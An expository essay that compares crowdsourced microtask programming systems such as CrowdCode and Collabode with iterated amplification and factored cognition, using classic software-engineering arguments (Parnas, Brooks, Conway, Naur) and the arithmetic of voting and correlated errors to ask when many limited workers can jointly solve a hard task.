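# What crowdsourced and microtask software development reveals about the limits of task decomposition

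## Microtasks, amplification and the question that joins them

In microtask programming, many people each spend a few minutes on one small piece of a program, usually a single function or test, without learning how the rest works. Researchers have built systems for it since about 2011, largely in the hope of opening software projects to people who have ten minutes to spare and don't want to spend days learning a codebase. Iterated amplification, proposed in 2018, is a method for training AI systems on questions too hard for any person to answer or check alone. A person splits the question, copies of the AI system answer the pieces, and the system is then trained on the combined answer. The two methods have different aims, but each will work only if many limited workers, each handling a small piece, can together do what none of them could do alone.

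*Microtask Programming*, by LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues, describes a microtask done by Alice, an invented programmer, on CrowdCode, a website for microtask programming. The system assigns her one function, moveElement, which should move a shape in a drawing program. She sees a description of the function, the program's data types and some pseudocode (a plan written partly in English) from an earlier contributor. She has ten minutes. She turns part of the pseudocode into code. She thinks a separate function should check that the shape is a legal one, so she writes a short request for a function called validElementType and calls it as though it already existed. She then submits moveElement for someone else to finish. If she had run out of time, CrowdCode would have discarded her work.

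*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), which introduced iterated amplification, illustrates an amplification step with the choice between two designs for a city's transit system. A person facing this choice asks for help with smaller questions: which design would be more useful, which would cost more, and what could go wrong with each. Separate copies of an AI model answer these questions, and the person decides how much weight to give each answer. Whoever takes the cost question can split it further, into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and pass those parts to more copies.

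Alice and the copy that estimates costs both work from a short written request and depend on strangers having made compatible assumptions. In the same invented session, a second programmer has to write a test for moveElement and realizes that he doesn't know which coordinate system the program uses. He asks in the chat, and Alice happens to be there to answer. The transit question can go wrong in the same way. If one copy counts costs over thirty years and another counts benefits over ten, the comparison is worthless even if both answers are sound.

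### The basic terms

The drawing program can supply an example of each.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Microtask | A short, self-contained piece of work with one stated objective, which a worker does in minutes without knowing the whole project | Write the body of moveElement from its description |
| Decomposition | Dividing a task into subtasks whose results somebody later combines | Splitting the program into functions that move, resize and delete shapes |
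| Workflow | The set of subtasks, their order and the rules by which results pass between them | One worker writes moveElement, another tests it, and a failed test sends it back for repair |
| Context | What a worker must know about the rest of the project to do a subtask well | Whether the vertical coordinate grows upward or downward |
| Specification | The written statement of what a piece of software must do | "Moves a shape by the given distances and leaves its size unchanged" |
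| Global coherence | The property that separately made parts share the same assumptions and serve one design | Every function measures a shape's position from the same corner |
| Integration error | A fault that appears only when somebody combines parts that each passed their own checks | moveElement works in pixels and the printing function in millimeters, and both pass their tests |
| Coordinator | A person or agent with a view of the whole who divides the work, settles conflicts and assembles the result | The architect who draws up the list of functions and rules on the units |
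| Test oracle | Any reliable means of telling whether an output is right | A test that moves a rectangle five units right and checks where it ends up |

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza distinguish microtasks from larger tasks by the time they take, the context they require and how specific their objectives are. An ordinary bug fix can take hours, because the developer has to reproduce the fault, read several files and work out what else a fix might break. A microtask can take under 15 minutes and comes with everything the worker should need.

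In *Harnessing the Crowd*, LaToza, Towne and van der Hoek hypothesized that much of the context in common programming tasks fits into the interfaces of functions, meaning their inputs, their outputs and a description of what they do. They soon had to require functions without side effects, such as changing data elsewhere in the program or redrawing the screen, because inputs and outputs do not capture those effects. Even then, the specification is often a worker's only context, so the worker has to guess whatever it leaves out. If one worker writes a function and another writes its test from the same description, they can guess differently.

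Workflows vary in how much can be planned ahead. Soylent, a system for editing text with crowd workers, uses the same sequence for every passage, in which some workers find a problem, others fix it, and others vote on the fixes. LaToza and colleagues point out that programming allows no such fixed sequence, because nobody can schedule the repair of a function before the function and its failing test exist. CrowdCode therefore creates microtasks as the program grows. In the invented session, a test of moveElement fails, and a worker traces the failure to validElementType, which rejects a shape it should accept. The next worker finds that validElementType needs another input to check the shape correctly. Adding the input changes the interface, so CrowdCode creates further microtasks for every place that calls the function. Alice could not have foreseen these changes while working on moveElement.

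### Three ways of being weak

A weak worker is any human or AI that could not do the whole task alone. Workers fall short for different reasons, and dividing the work helps with some of those reasons more than others.

Crowd workers can lack skill, time or context. In *A Vision of Crowd Development*, LaToza and van der Hoek imagine a biology student who receives pseudocode for a complicated graph algorithm, has never seen anything like it, and skips the task. Smaller pieces help this student only if somebody can cut the algorithm into steps the student understands. Their cyclist on a train, who feels like programming for a few minutes, lacks only time, and more workers can make up for that as long as the work can be divided. An expert who sees only one function lacks context. Decomposition itself creates this problem, because workers given smaller pieces know less about the rest of the program.

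An experiment that gives professional programmers ten minutes and one function therefore tests the effects of too little time and context, but not of too little skill, which is the main problem with an AI model early in its training.

### Factored cognition and the question tree

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that many small, mostly independent steps, each done by a worker with little context, can together answer hard questions as well as a capable person with plenty of time, or better. The phrase "mostly independent" comes from *Factored Cognition*, a primer by Ought, the nonprofit research group that did much to develop the idea. Nearly all of the difficulty comes from the ways the steps still depend on each other.

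Ought (2018) described the procedure in a talk. A person receives a question in a workspace, an electronic page where they can take notes, ask subquestions or reply. Each subquestion opens a new workspace for a different person, who has the same choices. The first person uses the answers to write a reply, which goes to whoever asked the question. The questions form a tree with the original question at its root. Each person works only for a short time, such as 15 minutes, and only questions and answers pass between workspaces. Workers pass long material, such as a book, as a pointer, which is a reference that the next worker can open a little at a time or pass on unopened.

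The isolation is deliberate, because someone who works on a problem for a week builds up an understanding they never write down, and a machine cannot learn from a record that omits it. Short, separate turns force workers to write down every step, but they also remove much of what makes people good at hard problems. Ought gives the example of an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. Readers usually reach it after working through many easier problems, which a stranger with 15 minutes has not done. Ought presents factored cognition as a research question and adds that a positive answer would not amount to a method for making AI systems safe. Later experiments, including a relay of programmers, tested the hypothesis with human workers.

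A tree of subquestions grows quickly with each level. If every worker above the bottom level asks five subquestions and the tree has four levels below the root, it has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 nodes, and each node is one worker's turn. At 15 minutes a turn, that is about 195 hours of work. A fifth level would bring the total to 3,906 nodes. In the four-level tree, the person at the root reads five answers and doesn't see the other 775.

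Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses f(x, n) for the answer to a task x when the system may call on a human worker at most n times. Removing the limit on n gives HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a human who can consult copies of the same human, who can consult further copies, without end. Nobody can run HCH, but it defines what training should aim for, which is the conclusion this particular person would reach with an endless supply of assistants exactly as able and well-meaning as they are.

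### Training a model to imitate the tree

Even 781 turns per question is far too many for everyday use, so iterated amplification trains a model to skip the tree. Christiano and colleagues write H for the human, X for the model and $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the two working together. Four processes run side by side:

1. The human answers sample questions with X's help. For a question Q the human asks a subquestion Q₁, receives X's answer A₁, and goes on like this for a fixed number of subquestions before writing a final answer A. The system records every step.
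2. A second model, H′, learns to predict the human's decisions: which subquestion to ask next, and what to answer in the end. This saves human labor, because H′ can then stand in for the human.
3. H′ and X together answer fresh questions, and the system stores the answers.
4. X learns to produce those answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

At first X answers at random, so the human answers the easy questions unaided, and X learns to answer those. The human can then use X for easy subquestions and answer slightly harder questions, which X learns next. Suppose X has learned to imitate the unaided human, and the human always asks five subquestions. After four more rounds of perfect imitation, X would give in one step the answer of the 781-node tree, though nobody had to build more than one level of it. The finished model contains no record of the tree and will generally reach its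 answers in some other way.

The explainer *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* uses "distillation" for the step in which the model learns to reproduce the combined answer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses "imitative amplification" for the version that trains by imitation, as here. The explainer also compares the method to AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself the board game Go. In AlphaGo Zero, a slow search through possible moves improves on a network's first guess, and the network then learns to predict what the search would choose. Christiano and colleagues say the key difference between their method and similar methods for playing games is that theirs has no external objective, such as Go's rules for deciding who won.

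Amplification is meant to help people supervise models more capable than themselves. An overseer cannot judge such a model's work unaided, but may be able to with the help of many copies of the model, provided that the person and the copies together remain more capable than a single copy. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) presents the technique as a way to specify goals "beyond human scale". The post *Machine Learning Projects on IDA* adds that people must at least know roughly how to approach the task and be able to solve easy cases reliably.

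That proviso is essential because the combined answer is X's training target and the only standard X can be held to. If something is lost in splitting a question and recombining the answers, X learns to give answers with the same flaw, and the human relies on that same X for subanswers in the next round. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* sets further conditions. Both steps must preserve the human's aims as well as the quality of the work, and at least some people must be able to keep improving their results as they gain assistants.

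Christiano and colleagues think the assumption is realistic. It requires only that ten copies together do somewhat better than one, say by 10 percent. The copies can work one after another, and they have no office politics. As support, the paper cites human organizations, which often outperform individuals. The paper acknowledges that its own experiments could not settle whether the assumption holds, because they used five algorithmic puzzles and a hand-written program in place of the human. In one puzzle, the model had to find where an element x ends up after a shuffle σ has acted on it 2k times. The program split the task without losing anything by using the identity $\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))$, which means applying the shuffle k times and then k times more. No such identity exists for transit systems, so the argument depends on the comparison with human organizations. Crowds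 of programmers who each work for a few minutes resemble the tree much more closely than an ordinary company does.

### What could go wrong, and why software would show it

One possible failure is a loss of global coherence. Some decisions, such as how a program stores its data, affect code all over the project, and no single microtask contains them. LaToza and van der Hoek ask whether people making decisions in parallel can produce a coherent design, and leave the question open. A tree of subquestions has the same problem whenever two branches need a shared assumption that nobody wrote down.

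Ought's taxonomy also includes the worry that integration errors could stay hidden because nobody sees the whole task. Every worker in the tree could act sensibly on what they can see, and no step would look like a mistake, yet the overall result could still be wrong.

Divided work may also succeed only when a skilled coordinator who understands the entire task has drawn up the pieces. One good architect may be enough for a software project, but the 781-node tree has 156 nodes at which a worker must split a question and combine the answers, so it needs 156 competent coordinators, each with 15 minutes.

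Software is a good place to look for these failures because its parts depend heavily on one another. LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues, in *Ask the Crowd*, call programming work "inherently interdependent". A program whose functions assume different units will misbehave, however good each function is, whereas most readers may miss a contradiction between two sections of an essay. A transit planner might wait ten years for data, but programmers can find some errors by running the program, although tests catch only what somebody thought to test.

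Software is an easier case for decomposition than the questions amplification is meant for, because workers can run the program and repair what breaks. If divided work fails even in software, there is little reason to expect it to succeed on questions that offer no such check. Success in software is harder to interpret, because some of it may be due to the tests, which those questions lack.

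## What theory predicts about dividing a program

Software engineers argued about how to divide a program decades before anyone tried dividing one among a crowd. Four texts published between 1968 and 1985 contain most of the argument. All four address the problem that people writing separate pieces still have to share something, but they differ on what that is and whether anyone can write it down. Probability theory adds an argument about how small errors build up over many steps.

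### Dividing by step or by hidden decision

The clearest worked example, in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972), is a program that makes a keyword-in-context index. The program reads lines, such as book titles, makes every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. "Maps of Old Rome" also appears as "Rome Maps of Old", so a reader can find it under R. A good programmer could write the program in a week or two, but Parnas treated it as a large project and divided it into modules in two different ways.

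The division by processing step has one module to read the lines into memory, one to make the shifts, one to alphabetize them, one to print them, and a master module that calls the others in order. Parnas thought most programmers would propose something like it. The division by hidden decision starts with a list of decisions that might change and assigns each to one module, which hides it from the others. Only the line-storage module depends on how the program stores text. Any other module that needs the third character of a word calls a function to get it. The circular shifter works the same way, so no other module depends on whether it stores the shifts or computes them on request.

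Once assembled, the two programs could be identical. The divisions differ in who has to know what, and therefore in how much work a later change causes:

| Choice that may change | Modules affected, division by step | Modules affected, division by hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | Every module | Line storage |
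| Keeping an index of the shifts instead of the full shifts | Circular shift, alphabetizing, output | Circular shifter |
| Alphabetizing everything once, in advance | Alphabetizing, output | Alphabetizer |

Dividing the program by step also delays the start of separate work. The modules exchange data through tables in memory, so the groups writing the modules must first design those tables together. If the program is divided by hidden decision, the groups need to agree on little more than function names and the inputs each function takes.

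CrowdCode's designers hoped for something close to this when they gave each worker little more than a function's description. But Parnas put a data structure and all the procedures that read or change it into a single module, whereas a microtask usually covers one function. Several strangers may therefore be writing functions that depend on the same hidden decision. Similarly, in the transit example, the choice of how many years to count isn't assigned to any branch.

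Whoever divides the work must also foresee what will change, and even Parnas did not fully manage this. His design for the circular shifter specified the order of the shifts, which ruled out a version that produced them already alphabetized. He noticed this only in hindsight and called it a design error. His evidence is thin. It comes mainly from this small program, a class project and a language translator, and he admitted that his view of which division was easier to understand was subjective. The table is harder to dispute because it follows from the information each module depends on.

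### Who has to talk to whom

Brooks (1975) argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that workers and months are interchangeable only when the workers do not need to communicate, as in picking cotton. He drew on his experience with IBM's System/360 computers and their operating system, which had more than 1,000 people working on it at its peak. Each new worker on a software project needs training and may also have to coordinate with everyone already there. A group of n workers contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 7 workers form 21 pairs and 50 workers form 1,225. If every pair in the group of 50 needed to talk for an hour a week, each worker would spend 49 hours a week in conversation.

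Brooks's Law follows from this: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks called it an outrageous oversimplification, but he supported it with an example. Three people have four months for a job estimated at 12 person-months, and the first month's work takes two months. Nine person-months of work remain, with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them, which uses three unplanned person-months, and the team must also divide the work again among five. At the end of the third month, the project is as late as if nobody had joined.

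His other main claim concerns conceptual integrity, meaning that a system reflects one set of design ideas throughout. He considered it the most important quality of a design, would leave out good features to keep it, and thought it had to come "from one mind, or from a very small number of agreeing resonant minds". Since large systems still need many people, Brooks wanted a few architects to decide what users would see, while others worked out how to build it. He also took up a proposal for "surgical" teams of ten, in which one chief programmer designs and writes the code and the other nine assist. With 20 such teams, a project of 200 people only has to coordinate the 20 chief programmers, who form 190 pairs, instead of the 19,900 pairs among all 200 people.

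Microtask systems reduce the number of conversations much further. The 781-node question tree contains 304,590 pairs of workers but only 780 lines of communication, each joining a worker to whoever asked the question. However, the formula counts the pairs who may need to talk, and two workers may still need to talk even if no line joins them.

Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, reasoned that if two parts of a system interact, the groups that designed them must have agreed on an interface, which requires communication. If the groups cannot communicate, their parts will not work together in any way that requires an agreement. The structure of the system therefore copies the communication structure of the organization that made it, a claim now known as Conway's law. In one of his examples, a research organization assigned five people to one compiler (a program that translates code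 into a form a computer can run) and three to another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three.

Conway put his "proof" in quotation marks and conceded in a note that the claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as negotiation. According to the website Softpanorama, researchers at Harvard Business School later found strong evidence for Conway's law, and their results fit the view that distributed teams tend to make more modular products. That would be encouraging for microtasks if the modules were the right ones, but Conway also pointed out that each act of delegation narrows the range of designs a group can still reach, and that the first design is almost never the best. Workers in a microtask project cannot renegotiate the boundaries among themselves, so a poor first division stays in place until a coordinator notices it.

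### Knowledge that stays with the programmers

A coordinator can respond to all these difficulties with better interfaces, a single architect or a new division of the work. Each remedy works only if somebody can write down what the workers need to know. Naur (1985) denied in *Programming as Theory Building* that this is possible, so his is the strongest theoretical objection to work without context.

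Naur held that the main product of programming is the understanding that programmers acquire, and that the code is secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. According to Naur, programmers who have the theory of a program know more than its documents contain. They can explain how each part corresponds to something in the world, say why each part is the way it is, and see how best to fit in a change. Fitting in a change depends on recognizing that a new demand resembles something the program already does. He thought nobody could write rules for this, just as nobody could write rules for recognizing a face.

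Naur's main case is a compiler. Group A wrote it, and group B set out to extend it for a slightly larger programming language. Group B had the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design and access to group A for advice. In several major cases, group B still proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's structure, instead of using facilities that the documents described at length. Group A saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible under the additions but was no longer effective.

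If Naur was right, an isolated worker on a ten-minute task has no time to build a theory of the program and nobody to learn it from. A question tree has the same weakness. Naur noted that programmers can often make a change in many correct ways, and that only someone with the theory can tell which ones fit the design. A test suite would pass them all, so tests may not reveal the damage. Because programmers need the theory, he also concluded that employers could not treat them as replaceable parts.

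Naur relied on two cases that he had experienced or heard about from people involved, with no controlled comparison. Group B did finish its compiler, and review by a few people who understood the design saved it. This suggests that not every worker needs the theory as long as somebody who has it checks the work, though the project then depends on a skilled coordinator. Naur was also inconsistent about how much readers can recover from documents alone. He called it "strictly impossible" to re-establish a program's theory this way, but then described the attempt as costly and likely to produce a somewhat different theory. A different theory that works would be enough for most purposes.

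AI agents that write code have revived the dispute, because many of them begin each session with no memory of the last. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues that the theory must therefore live outside the agent, mainly in code that people and machines can inspect and run. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) holds that well-written natural language can convey the theory. Neither position refutes Naur, since an agent's need for a written theory does not show that writing can hold one. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) offers more direct evidence. Its experiments used a model's internal activity to recover properties of the current program and of later versions the agent had not yet written. An agent can apparently build some understanding of a program by working on it. But these agents worked through dozens of steps on one codebase, much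 more contact than a microtask allows, and predicting a program's properties is easier than justifying its design.

### How errors add up, and when voting helps

Suppose a task takes s steps, each step is right with probability p, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. The task then succeeds with probability $p^s$, which is about 37 percent for 100 steps and p = 0.99. If every node of the 781-node tree had to be right, workers with the same accuracy would succeed about once in 2,500 attempts.

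Repeating each step helps a great deal. If three workers do it independently and the majority wins, the step is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.9997$$

and 100 such steps succeed about 97 percent of the time. The 781-node tree would succeed about 79 percent of the time, at three times the cost.

Voting also gives a reason to make the pieces small. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, analyzed a rule under which AI agents keep answering until one answer leads every other by k votes. If the right answer has only one rival, and each agent handles m steps, the whole task succeeds with probability

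$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s/m}$$

If each agent does one step and gets it right 99 percent of the time, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes gives a 36 percent chance of completing a million steps without an error, and requiring a lead of four gives a 99 percent chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But if each agent had to do 1,000 steps before anyone voted, only about one attempt in 23,000 would be entirely right, and collecting enough matching answers would take an enormous number of attempts. Meyerson and colleagues used one-step voting to complete a puzzle of more than a million steps without an error, after giving every agent the strategy in advance.

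All of this assumes that workers make their mistakes independently. If a specification says "feet" where it should say "meters", three careful workers will make the same error and vote unanimously for the wrong answer. Even rare shared errors matter. Suppose each worker still errs on 1 percent of steps, but in a tenth of those cases all the workers err together. Three voters then complete 100 steps correctly about 88 percent of the time, and adding more voters cannot raise this above about 90 percent.

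Programmers working separately can make the same errors even when the specification is sound. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities separately write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of a million tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

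*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes these shared failures partly to ambiguous specifications. Knight and Leveson did not think ambiguity was the cause, because an earlier experiment had already exposed the ambiguities in their specification and they had rewritten it. They suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, but they did not conclude that voting is useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton, who found that several versions can be more reliable than one even when they are not independent.

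AI models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

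A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows why more voters help so little. If N voters are each right with probability p and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr)$$

When the correlation between voters' errors is ρ = 0.2, 15 voters are worth about four independent ones, and a crowd of any size is worth at most five. Amplification uses copies of a single model, so it is particularly vulnerable to shared errors.

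A tree can also lose information its workers had. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine workers whose votes go to three leads, each of whom passes on only the majority verdict. If each worker independently errs 30 percent of the time, the final verdict is wrong 12.0 percent of the time, compared with 9.9 percent for a single majority vote of all nine.

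### What studies of crowds should find

The arguments make predictions that studies of real crowds can check:

1. If Parnas is right, faults will cluster around choices that several workers depend on, such as data formats and units. A change the coordinator did not foresee will reopen many finished microtasks.
2. If Brooks is right, each extra worker will help less than the one before, even where the system bars conversation, because the missing conversations will return as questions, waiting and rework. Crowds that follow one architect will produce more consistent programs than crowds that share the design work.
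3. If Conway is right, the program's structure will follow the task list, and the worst mismatches will occur between parts whose makers had no way to talk. The same workers, given a different division, will produce a different design.
4. If Naur is right, crowds will be better at building a first version than at changing it, and tests will miss much of the decline. Workers who stay with a project will outperform equally skilled newcomers who have the same documents. A crowd of newcomers that cleanly modified a large program from its documents alone would be strong evidence against him.
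5. If the arithmetic of voting holds for crowds, having several workers repeat a task will remove slips but leave shared misunderstandings. When workers read a description in different ways, as some did in CrowdCode, their disagreement at least reveals the problem. When they all misread it in the same way, they will agree on the wrong answer.

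## Prototype studies of programming by microtask

### One programmer with hired assistants

Collabode, one of the first systems for dividing programming work into tasks of a few minutes, kept one person in charge. Goldman, Little and Miller described it in *Real-Time Collaborative Coding in a Web IDE* (2011) as a website where several people could edit the same Java program at once. Programmers saw each other's changes as they typed, but a change joined the shared version only once it caused no compilation errors, which a computer can detect without running the program. In one way of using the site, which Goldman called micro-outsourcing, an "original programmer" who knows the whole program writes short requests, and remote assistants open the project, complete them and leave.

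Goldman had first tried two simpler arrangements. When everyone edited one copy of the program, it always contained errors, and the original programmer could rarely test it. When each assistant had a separate copy, the original programmer had to merge the results by hand, which took too much effort for such small pieces. Collabode's automatic merging eased both problems but did not stop integration errors, because a change can compile and still break someone else's code when the program runs.

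*Software Development with Real-Time Collaborative Editing* (Goldman, 2012) reports a trial with nine original programmers (seven students and two professionals) and 21 assistants from oDesk, a website for hiring freelancers, who had all passed two short programming tests. In sessions with 60 to 80 minutes of programming, the original programmers worked on problems such as finding the largest images on a web page, and sent the assistants 45 tasks. The median task took about 13 minutes. The original programmers rated 71 percent of the tasks as having made "OK" or "excellent" progress. Short, exact requests did best, such as one for a constructor (the code that sets up a new object) or for a clearly specified test.

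The original programmers estimated that they spent an average of 47 percent of their time managing assistants and reviewing their work. Much of the effort went into explaining, and one original programmer would rather have written the code than "explain the whole thing again to everybody". The same person asked an assistant to "hand-calculate" the maximum flow through a small network, so that there would be a known answer to test against. The assistant didn't know that the project's goal was a program to compute the flow, and began writing one. A second request, which added a sentence with a blank for the answer, succeeded.

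Reviewing was also unreliable. One original programmer hoped to use an assistant's regular expression, a compact pattern for searching text, without having to understand it. It looked correct and matched an example the programmer had found online, but it contained a fault. The programmer found the fault only by working through the pattern piece by piece. Two others wasted time on correct code because its last line made it look wrong. Many said that outsourcing lost its benefit once they had to understand the code anyway.

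One original programmer pointed out that someone working alone would go back and reorganize other code that made a task harder, but assistants with such narrow tasks could not. Still, Collabode's assistants could at least see the rest of the program, and one warned an original programmer about a problem with how the project stored its graph.

The 47 percent figure comes from nine people's recollections of their first session, and several of them said they were only beginning to learn how to outsource well. The nine also estimated that they spent a median of 32 percent of the session working on their own code while assistants made useful progress. LaToza and colleagues were more pessimistic, reasoning that a manager would spend more time writing every short task and checking every result than doing the work alone, and they designed CrowdCode to work without a manager.

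### How CrowdCode creates and passes on work

CrowdCode stores a program as a graph of functions and tests, with links showing which functions call which others and which function each test checks. LaToza, Chiquillo and colleagues explained in *CrowdCode* that changes to the graph create the microtasks, so nobody has to write a plan in advance. The system tracks whether each function has a description, whether its code is complete, and whether it fails any test. A function with a description but no code leads to two microtasks, one to start the code and one to list test cases. Once the code is complete, CrowdCode runs the tests, and each failure leads to a debugging microtask.

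Workers hand over unfinished functions through pseudocode. While any line of a function is marked as pseudocode, CrowdCode treats the function as incomplete and offers it to another worker. In one session, participants wrote the function createAction, which turns a mouse click and a command such as "Move" or "Rectangle" into a change to a drawing. One worker wrote the code for a single command and left notes for the others. A second worker rearranged how the function chose between commands, and a third filled in more of them.

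A request for a new function, like Alice's for validElementType, involves more workers. One worker searches the existing functions for one that already does the job. If there is none, another worker writes a description and a signature (the function's name, inputs and return type). CrowdCode then creates microtasks to write and test the new function, and another to add a proper call to it in moveElement.

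Only one worker at a time can edit a given function or test. If moveElement fails a test and also needs a change because validElementType has a new signature, one job waits in a queue until a worker finishes the other. Workers therefore never overwrite each other's edits, but two people working on different functions can still make contradictory assumptions.

LaToza and colleagues arrived at this rule after trying tasks that covered several functions. A debugging task, for example, would create microtasks in a number of functions and remain open until somebody had definitely located the bug. Meanwhile, other workers kept changing those functions, some of which might also belong to other debugging tasks. Because the faulty function might already have changed, it was hard to determine whether a worker had found the bug. The designers called such tasks "challenging and fragile" and dropped them.

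When a worker changes a function's signature, CrowdCode creates a microtask for every function that calls it and for every test of it, and shows the old and new versions side by side. Early versions of CrowdCode also sent notices when somebody edited a function's description. Workers often edited descriptions only to fix spelling or make the text clearer, and the notices created so much pointless work that the designers later limited them to signature changes and relied on tests to catch the rest. This system can miss integration errors. If somebody rewrites a function to return millimeters instead of pixels, it still takes and returns a number, so its signature doesn't change and nobody working on the functions that call it will be notified unless a test fails.

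### Debugging one function at a time

Programmers usually find a bug by following it from function to function. Workers who can open only one function cannot do this, so CrowdCode lets them override what another function returns.

In the invented session, a worker traces moveElement's failed test to validElementType. The debugging microtask shows moveElement's code and the value that each function call returned during the test. validElementType returned "false" for a shape that should be valid according to the function's description. The worker cannot open validElementType, but can replace "false" with "true" and rerun the test. The test now passes, so the fault was not in moveElement's own code.

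When the worker submits this, CrowdCode turns the override into a new test, which requires validElementType to return "true" for that shape. The test fails, and a second worker receives validElementType together with the failing test. The second worker only has to add the function's missing input and the code that uses it. If the fault were instead in a function that validElementType calls, the second worker could override that call and pass the problem on again.

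This turns a search through the whole program into a series of small decisions, each about one function. Each decision depends on descriptions that are good enough to show which side of a call is wrong. Suppose instead that moveElement works in pixels, the function it calls works in millimeters, and neither description mentions units. A worker debugging moveElement would override the result with a number in pixels. The worker who received the other function would then have a new test requiring pixels and older tests requiring millimeters, with no way to tell which was right. They could report one of the tests as faulty, but the choice of units affects the whole program, and no microtask exists for making it.

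### What the client still had to decide

LaToza, Towne and colleagues had been much more ambitious in *Crowd Development* (2013), which asked whether a million workers could build a large application in a day. It also asked how a crowd could create a system with conceptual integrity, Brooks's term for a program that reflects one set of ideas. CrowdCode did not address that question. Instead, a client, the person who wants the software, had to supply a description and signature for each main function, along with all the data types. In the drawing program, for instance, a data type called Element lists everything the program stores about a shape.

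LaToza and colleagues gave two reasons for keeping data types away from the crowd. Designing good data types requires understanding the entire program, which no worker did, and every change to a type could force changes to all the functions and tests that used it. A data type that every function can see is the kind of decision Parnas wanted to hide inside one module. CrowdCode left the types visible and had the client set them before work began.

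The crowd did not work on requirements, architecture or user interfaces either. Most real applications have data that several functions can change, which the ban on side effects ruled out. LaToza and colleagues acknowledged that the client carried "a significant burden". CrowdCode no longer needed a manager to supervise each task, but it still needed a skilled coordinator at the start.

### Checkers and a drawing program

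In the first study of CrowdCode, at a California university in 2014, twelve participants sat in separate rooms and tried to program the rules of checkers. All had or were working on graduate degrees in computing or related fields. The researchers supplied descriptions of two functions and several data types. In 14.25 person-hours, the crowd completed 265 microtasks and wrote 480 lines of code in 16 functions, along with 61 tests, but did not finish the game.

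Some workers had to wait at the beginning because two functions gave twelve people very little to do, and the first workers to receive the functions kept them for a long time. A more serious problem was that workers who wrote descriptions of new functions sometimes gave the wrong data type, such as "String" (plain text) where the function needed one of the client's types. The workers who then wrote the tests could see the mistake, but CrowdCode gave them no way to report a faulty signature, so they had to use the wrong type. Parnas's argument implies that shared choices like these will cause trouble. LaToza and colleagues concluded that workers must be able to correct anything other workers produce.

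The version of CrowdCode in the 2018 study let workers report such faults. It also added reviews, in which a second worker scored every contribution except debugging work and searches for existing functions. Any contribution rated three stars or fewer out of five went to somebody new for revision. A strict ten-minute limit replaced the earlier reminders, partly because one worker in an informal trial had spent 66 minutes on a single microtask.

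Fourteen developers from the United States, Argentina, Brazil and Portugal took part, with between two months and 12 years of experience in industry. They worked online for five hours in two separate crowds, one of six people and one of eight. Each crowd had to build the core of a drawing program from descriptions of four functions. Together the two crowds completed 1,008 microtasks, which took 44 hours of work:

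| Microtask | Number completed | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| Review another worker's contribution | 487 | 37% |
| Write one test | 260 | 22% |
| Write or continue a function | 100 | 17% |
| List the test cases for a function | 70 | 11% |
| Debug a function | 32 | 5% |
| Describe a new function | 24 | 4% |
| Search for an existing function | 19 | 1% |
| Add a call to a function | 16 | 2% |

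They produced 490 lines of program and 2,920 lines of tests, and spent only about a quarter of their working time editing the program itself. They wrote 11 lines of program per hour of work, compared with 34 in the checkers study, although the two studies set different tasks and lines of code are a crude measure. Workers also needed time to learn each new kind of microtask. The median worker took five and a half minutes over a microtask of an unfamiliar type, compared with a minute and a half otherwise.

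Neither crowd finished its program. To judge the results, the researchers wrote their own tests and edited each program until it passed them all. In the program by the crowd of six, they changed 3 percent of the lines (seven lines) and added another 3 percent (six lines). In the program by the crowd of eight, they changed 12 percent and added 25 percent, including two functions that workers had requested but nobody had yet written. These figures measure the size of the repairs, not the effort of finding what to repair. The researchers could also see the whole program while making the repairs.

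The larger crowd also got less done. Its members spent 19 of their combined 40 hours on microtasks they submitted, while the crowd of six spent 25 of 30. Two sessions with different people are not enough to show that size was the reason, though Brooks would have expected extra people to help less.

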